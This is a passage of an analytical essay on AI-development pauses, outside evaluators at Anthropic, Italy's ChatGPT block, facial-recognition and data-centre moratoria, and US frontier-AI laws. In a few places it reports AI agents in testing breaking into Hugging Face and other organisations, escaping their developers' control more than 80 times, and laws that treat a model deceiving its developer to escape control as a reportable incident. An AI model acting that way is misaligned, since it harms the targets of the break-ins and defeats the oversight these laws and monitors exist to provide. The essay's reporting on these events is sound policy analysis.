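Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and on 30 September 9to5Google covered Google's announcement of its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. But both companies must have prepared these models long before OpenAI paused, and the pause lasted only 11 days. OpenAI probably lost more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which left it without the new model it had planned for October. Brockman also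 said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up nearly half of that lead. He also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, so by his figures Chinese companies would not catch up even if every American company waited as long. The delay sets Anthropic back mainly because its American rivals did not join it. If they did, by the same figures, they could all wait considerably longer and still be ahead of Chinese models.

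The actual loss is probably less than six weeks of progress, because algorithms keep improving before the run starts. At the growth rates assumed in the earlier calculation of a compute cap's effect, the loss would be about three and a half weeks.

The delay is small relative to Anthropic's own speed. At the doubled pace that METR estimated in November, a company that loses six weeks a year still makes about 1.8 times its former annual progress. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old rate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training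 on its own, though the pace might increase further.

Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever the sacrifice and whatever competitors do. He is among those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build the technology first and the world would miss its benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei does not explain the basis for this belief or how he would find out that he was wrong.

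A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with illustrative odds, supposing that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60% of the time if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad choice, but the case for continuing is weaker than it seems because Anthropic may not win the race. If it has an even chance of winning, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Stopping would be better if it shocked rivals and governments into taking enough care to raise their odds from 60% to more than 70%. Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about whether that would happen, and no leading company has tried it.

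### Whether the pauses serve the companies

Announcing restraint can be good for business. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, wrote in The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* that Amodei's September proposals lacked detail and could be an attempt to head off regulation. Amodei published the second essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for care may reassure investors and customers. However, new shareholders probably won't welcome news that the next model will be late.

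Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. That is plausible, given how many of the industry's employees signed the July letter, but a convenient schedule is hard to expose if the official reason is also partly true. The first commenter, defending Anthropic, added that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would be harder to explain by scheduling.

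To settle this, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic had planned to start the run before it raised its standards, and what it used its computers for in the meantime, which release dates don't show. The company's main response to such suspicions is to give outsiders access.

### How much the embedded evaluators can see

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which he wanted every leading company to do. OpenAI then made the same promise. Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

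Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Groups in the middle tier can publish freely but see less, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do limited reviews and need permission to publish.

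This improves on the August pauses, because a team with such access could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had begun early, or whether researchers were using a new model during its 14-day wait. But the team would still have less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz calls the original commitments excellent but concludes that neither company has fully delivered on them, because each has intellectual property to protect and finds openness expensive and annoying.

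METR's report on Anthropic's speed illustrates the conflict, although that project began earlier and was separate from the embedded team. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data and interviews with researchers, then redacted much of the report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, but it is also commercially convenient for Anthropic. The redactions also prevent the public from seeing the best evidence of whether Anthropic is slowing down.

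The size of the team is another limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice, whereas six people would struggle just to read the documents that a frontier laboratory produces. Bank examiners also have the state's backing. Anthropic chose METR, and no law obliges the company to keep the team if the findings become inconvenient, though expelling it would attract attention.

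OpenAI's progress is less clear. It let in outside reviewers for the METR and Redwood pilot, but that review seems to have begun before the company promised employee-like access. The reviewers still could not confirm the repairs when they published.

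## Bans already imposed: ChatGPT in Italy, facial recognition and data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI could end their pauses whenever they chose. Governments have also imposed bans that the people affected could not end. These bans restricted who could use a product or where companies could build data centres, and none aimed to stop anyone from training a more powerful model. They are still useful evidence of how companies, police forces and ordinary users behave once something involving AI becomes illegal.

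### Italy's block of ChatGPT

ChatGPT went offline in Italy on 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter. A fault on 20 March had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante's main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a vast scale to train its models. It also objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about this collection or check users' ages.

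*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the authority ordered a temporary limit on the processing of personal data about people in Italy. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. OpenAI, not the authority, then blocked access from Italian internet addresses. The company restored the service on 28 April and kept the models it had already trained. It added an age check meant to exclude children under 13, fuller information about its use of data, and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data to train its models.

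A single national regulator had therefore got a leading AI company to change its product within a month, while the open letter had not persuaded anyone to pause. The regulator could keep OpenAI out of a large market, and the changes it accepted were easy for the company to make. OpenAI would presumably have resisted much harder if the regulator had required it to stop training its next model before returning.

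The regulator had less success with its later fine. In November 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no EU base in March 2023, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time of the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as the only fine of its kind in Europe, so none now stands. The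 emergency order got results in four weeks, whereas the full investigation took about 20 months to produce a fine.

### What the block did to programmers

The block came without warning and applied to one country, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared how programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, changed in Italy and in neighbouring countries. They assumed that the changes would have been the same without the block. Within weeks of the block, they reported that Italian developers' output had halved for two working days and then recovered.

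That result is weaker than it sounds. It refers only to the chance of publishing a software release, which about 2.4% of these users did on a given day. The estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the true relative fall could plausibly have been anything from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no reliable change, and neither did any measure among users who listed no organisation on their profile.

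A later version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first and reached quite different results.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Working days before and after | Two and two | Four and four |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any of several kinds of productive activity |
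| Main result | Down about 50% among users with an affiliation | No reliable change overall, up 8–9% among less experienced users |

The later estimate for all users is precise enough to make an overall fall of more than about 4% unlikely. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but seem to have closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests that make up much of routine maintenance). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. They concede that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

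There are also reasons to be cautious about these results. Kreitmeir and Raschky treated anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, but a veteran programmer can open a new account. They could see only public projects. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. And since only one country had a block, anything else that affected Italian programmers in the week before Easter could have produced the same pattern. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the block had happened a week earlier, and then as if it had happened in the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar effect. But *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same block, found that developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. Even the direction of the effect seems to depend on which programmers researchers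 count and how they define output.

The evidence that people got round the block is more consistent. Many people reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index of search interest than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days, which is consistent with people having found what they needed. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices.

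Whether this evasion matters depends on the purpose of the ban. The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and the company had reason to do so even if thousands of Italians were using VPNs. A ban meant to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists would fail if they could get around it within a few hours.

### What investors thought it cost

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated the cost of the block from share prices. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. They then compared companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, mainly in information and professional services, with the rest. During the block, shares in these exposed companies did about 9% worse in Italy than the pattern elsewhere would suggest.

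Much of that 9% comes from exposed companies in the rest of Europe, which beat unexposed ones by 4.7% over the same weeks, so exposed Italian companies fell only about 4% behind other Italian companies. Investors outside Italy may have been getting excited about AI while investors in Italy missed out. That would still be a cost of the block, but not a loss of existing business. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly. Smaller and younger companies did worse than larger and older ones, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them compete.

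The share prices of exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If investors had been reacting only to four weeks without a chatbot, prices should have fallen slightly and recovered when the block ended. Investors may have been more worried that Italy would regulate AI harshly in future, in which case the study measures the cost of an unpredictable regulator more than the value of the tool.

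The researchers also found that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. This became the main subject of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the block. The decline in forecasts was larger among those whose earlier reports looked most AI-written. This makes it more likely that the block caused the decline. The comparison between analysts of the same company is also more convincing than the one between share prices.

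### Facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, which compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. San Francisco was the first large American city to do so, and more than a dozen others followed. Supporters feared constant surveillance, and researchers had shown that commercial software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. The ban did not apply to private companies or federal agencies. It required little change from the city's police, who said they were not using the technology at the time.

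IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their own restrictions on facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition products. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year to give Congress time to pass a law, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law existed. Congress did not pass one, and Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. When the Justice Department disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, Amazon denied having relaxed the moratorium and pointed out that the software also has uses unrelated to faces. Later that year, Microsoft changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to ban American police from using it for facial recognition. Neither company appears to have lifted its moratorium. Campaigners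 thought IBM broke the spirit of its promise when it agreed in 2023 to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office.

These moratoria have lasted far longer than the AI companies' pauses of 2026, probably because they cost little. Police were a small market for all three companies. Specialists such as Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs posted online, kept selling to police.

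Some governments later loosened their bans on police use of facial recognition. Virginia effectively banned local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it with conditions in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but, as violent crime rose, permitted it in July 2022 for investigations of violent offences. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the city's rules did not allow.

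Police elsewhere got round bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. According to a Washington Post investigation published in May 2024, San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force and seem to have identified some suspects. These 18 known searches, in two large cities over several years, are far fewer than police would run if they used the technology freely. But the Post could count only recorded searches, and officers have a reason not to record requests that break the rules.

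Nobody seems to have published a good study of how the bans affected crime or arrests. The closest research, by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, looks at cities that adopted facial recognition. One of their studies linked adoption to larger racial disparities in arrests. A later one, of 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, linked it to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence and found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes. Cities that buy facial recognition probably also police differently in other ways, and a ban in a city that hardly used it would not simply reverse these effects. The research therefore gives some reason to think that bans do some harm, but it doesn't show how much.

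### Moratoria on data centres

Data centres are much harder to hide than a search on a police computer, and local governments already decide what companies may build. American towns and counties began passing moratoria on new data centres in 2025. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium that August. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that candidates critical of data centres had done well in that year's elections, especially in states with major new facilities, and that people were already complaining about electricity rates.

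States have been more hesitant. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) counted 14 that had considered a moratorium by June 2026. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one. The bill would have stopped data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She had wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill. MultiState (2026) also noted a trend towards ballot measures, which do not need a governor's signature.

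In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first US referendum against data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The city was the site of a planned $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, which Ballotpedia (2026) says would need about 3.5 gigawatts of power. The measure restricted only future projects. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a complete ban on data centers.

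In Washington, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. In June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, also called for a freeze. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, saw this as a sign that the idea had spread beyond the left of the party. Moderates such as Josh Gottheimer, however, wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. The bills with broader support would let construction continue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one from Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and others that would protect households from the cost of supplying data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it.

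Six days earlier, voters in ten states had decided a series of local measures. Early counts differed, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a final total of 41, of which 40 went in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. About half of the measures were in Ohio. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly every vote, although a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

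Only a few of these measures were outright bans, though news coverage often called them all bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for an outright ban. One measure in Kansas forbids for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others last only 180 days, or require voters' approval for large projects.

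### AI or electricity bills

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, thinks most commentators misread the vote. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He cites national polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and most want American companies to stop even if China doesn't. He also points to the election for governor of Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on data centres.

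An NBC exit poll seems to support him. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about superintelligence and how many about electricity bills. The figure also includes anyone who voted for a candidate because they wanted more data centres.

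People closer to the local campaigns mostly describe other motives. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. He considers building data centres in Black communities an environmental injustice. The stated purposes of Monterey Park's measure are to protect air, drinking water and public health and to prevent higher electricity and water rates. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, whose university polled Ohio in October, attributes the results to worries about electricity bills and the grid and to a demand for local control.

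The measures also fit the second explanation better. By the earlier estimate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 40 megawatts. A site capped at 25 megawatts could therefore perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, roughly three times what GPT-4 is thought to have taken. Such a cap makes sense as a way to protect a local grid, but very little sense as a way to prevent a dangerous model.

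Krueger may still be right about what Americans want, since the polls he cites were about AI itself, and no town could offer its voters a pause on AI. In a poll reported by OPB (2026), 66% of Oregon voters said they would temporarily block new data centres, while 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models. In Oregon, at least, support for regulating AI therefore goes beyond anger about data centres. Some politicians have combined the two causes. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, also wants a pause on AI development. However, an alliance based partly on electricity prices could weaken if companies paid for their own power, as several of the bills in Congress would require.

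### Whether building slowed

Local moratoria have stopped some projects. The developer in Monterey Park withdrew its plan after the city council imposed a moratorium, months before the public vote. Nationally, the effect looks small so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that amount and less than the Port Washington campus would use.

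These figures come from the trade press, and a count of delays would miss projects that developers withdrew or never proposed. It is also too early to see the effect of the November measures. The effect on construction over the next year or two will probably be modest, because state laws often protect projects that already have approval, and many towns act only after a developer has secured land and permits. The National Law Review article, which advises developers, adds that owners of approved or operating sites may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

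Some demand is moving to smaller sites. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest sites face delays, which would put some of these projects just under the new caps. Evidence that American moratoria have pushed construction into other towns or countries is harder to find, although a developer turned away by one county can try the next. Singapore is a clearer case. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began allowing a few again in 2022. Developers built just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which had very little capacity in 2021 and soon became one of the fastest-growing markets in the region. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of these developers anyway.

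A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than scattered local ones, but existing data centres would keep running, and companies could upgrade the chips in them. Krueger thinks a moratorium on new data centres is not enough and favours restricting the chips instead. Opponents of a moratorium usually cite jobs and tax revenue, both of which Donald Trump calls "enormous". PBS reports that data centres create local jobs, but fewer than the industry claims. If that is right, a town that refuses a data centre gives up less than the data centre's supporters say, which makes further local bans more likely.

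## State and federal laws on frontier AI in the United States

Several state legislatures now regulate AI models directly, which voters cannot do by turning away a data centre, because companies can train their models elsewhere. The state laws draw on a California bill that failed in 2024. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from passing more such laws.

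### The veto and the laws that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* lists shutoff switches, cybersecurity protections and safety testing before release among the bill's requirements. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that the bill set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether people would use the model in high-risk settings.

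A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill that selects models by size, so size cannot have been his whole objection to the first. The bigger difference between the two bills is how much they require. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. That September, California added SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI systems.

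| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Prevent critical harms, test before release, be able to shut models down, hire yearly auditors | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
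| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and have one outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and have an outside audit every year | $3 million | January 2028, with a few duties from 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register with the state and stay independent of the company audited | None for developers, who need not have an audit | January 2029, with some deadlines since moved up |

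SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 lets them release such a model if they publish a safety framework, follow it and do not lie about the risks. SB 53 also dropped the yearly audits and the shutdown requirement. For a first serious violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company required to publish a framework.

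SB 53 kept protections for whistleblowers and gives a company's own promises legal force, but it is a mild law. Dean Ball, who worked for the federal government until August 2025, criticises much state AI legislation, but in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye* he calls SB 53 not very harmful and in many ways good. He was far more worried by a Californian law on pricing algorithms that got less attention.

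### Whether the failed bill prepared the later ones

The link between the vetoed bill and SB 53 is better documented than most of the effects people claim for letters and campaigns. The same senator wrote both bills. When Newsom vetoed the first, he asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on the report they drafted in March 2025. Legislators in New York and Illinois then worked from similar texts. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois modelled its law on the other two, and that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Illinois therefore restored the yearly audits that California had dropped.

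Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the attack cannot have prompted it. It probably contributed to some of California's later measures. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes an executive order of 18 September in which Newsom sped up the new audit laws and raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside frontier companies. He also raised the idea of a government-verified "kill switch", similar to the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years earlier.

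So the veto supports the view that failed bills prepare later ones more than the view that such bills are futile. But the wait delayed oversight, since SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026 and the first ones in Illinois are due in 2028. No state law yet lets officials block a dangerous model before release, the part of the 2024 bill that might have changed the risk most. A weaker bill might also have passed in 2024 if Wiener had started with one.

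### What companies have done to comply

Most leading developers had voluntary frameworks before California's SB 53 required them, so publishing one was easy. It is harder to find out whether developers follow their frameworks, which they write themselves and can word loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its framework for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

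Nobody outside the government can count the incident reports, because companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and is not required to publish an anonymised summary until 2027.

The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, reportable incidents in Illinois include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a controlled test, to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. California's definition is similar. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in was not a reportable incident.

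Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to use SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch attempts to get past other organisations' security. OpenAI and Meta had at first lobbied against SB 53.

Mowshowitz makes a more basic criticism of the frameworks. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he concludes that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". Anthropic has presented the older policy as a voluntary one that can go further than the law. A decent reason to keep the two separate is that if every ambitious promise became enforceable, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to stop making them.

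The state can enforce only the framework that the law requires a company to write, not the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026 without needing permission. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its legally required framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. To prevent this, legislators would have to write minimum standards into the law, as SB 1047 did, instead of letting companies choose their own.

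### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had publicly disclosed. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the reported losses of control were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

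OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The problem may be general, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's two claims rest on older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. The first covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only about $200,000, though the state may count violations differently. More seriously, the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any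 profits it made from them.

No court is known to have fined a company under SB 53. The lawsuit may still show an indirect use for disclosure laws, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a published framework gives prosecutors more promises to compare with a company's conduct. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued four months after the attack. The Italian privacy regulator acted faster, issuing its order against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak.

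### A moratorium on state laws

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation rather than on AI development. It relied on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported that Amodei called the idea "far too blunt" and wanted a national disclosure requirement instead.

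On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. By November, Trump and House Republicans wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, but that attempt also failed.

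Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. This seems right, since preempting state law normally requires a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised.

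Federal pressure may influence state legislation even where it has no legal force. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from largely the same companies that SB 53 covers. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill, which a House committee had approved without dissent, died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

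Colorado also retreated, replacing its 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending with a milder one after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. But Colorado's businesses had complained about the old law for two years, so the state might have weakened it anyway. The order did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act later that month, or the Illinois House from passing SB 315 by 110 votes to 0.

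### From a ceiling to a floor

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill to regulate AI companies federally. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on how those companies develop models for a period of three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which in two days could exceed the maximum SB 53 allows for a violation.

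The draft had more support from industry than from the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among its supporters and the country's largest union federation among its critics. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum requirements into a federal maximum (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption of state laws.

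Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

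On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a new version. This version would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

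Courts might struggle to decide which law is stricter. The June federal draft would have required an audit every six months and given companies 15 days to report most incidents. Illinois will require only one audit a year but give companies just 72 hours to report. The federal rules would be stricter on audits and the state's on incidents, so a court would probably have to compare them clause by clause. Companies could then face a mixture of federal and state rules, which they wanted federal law to prevent.

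### Amodei's principles for legislation

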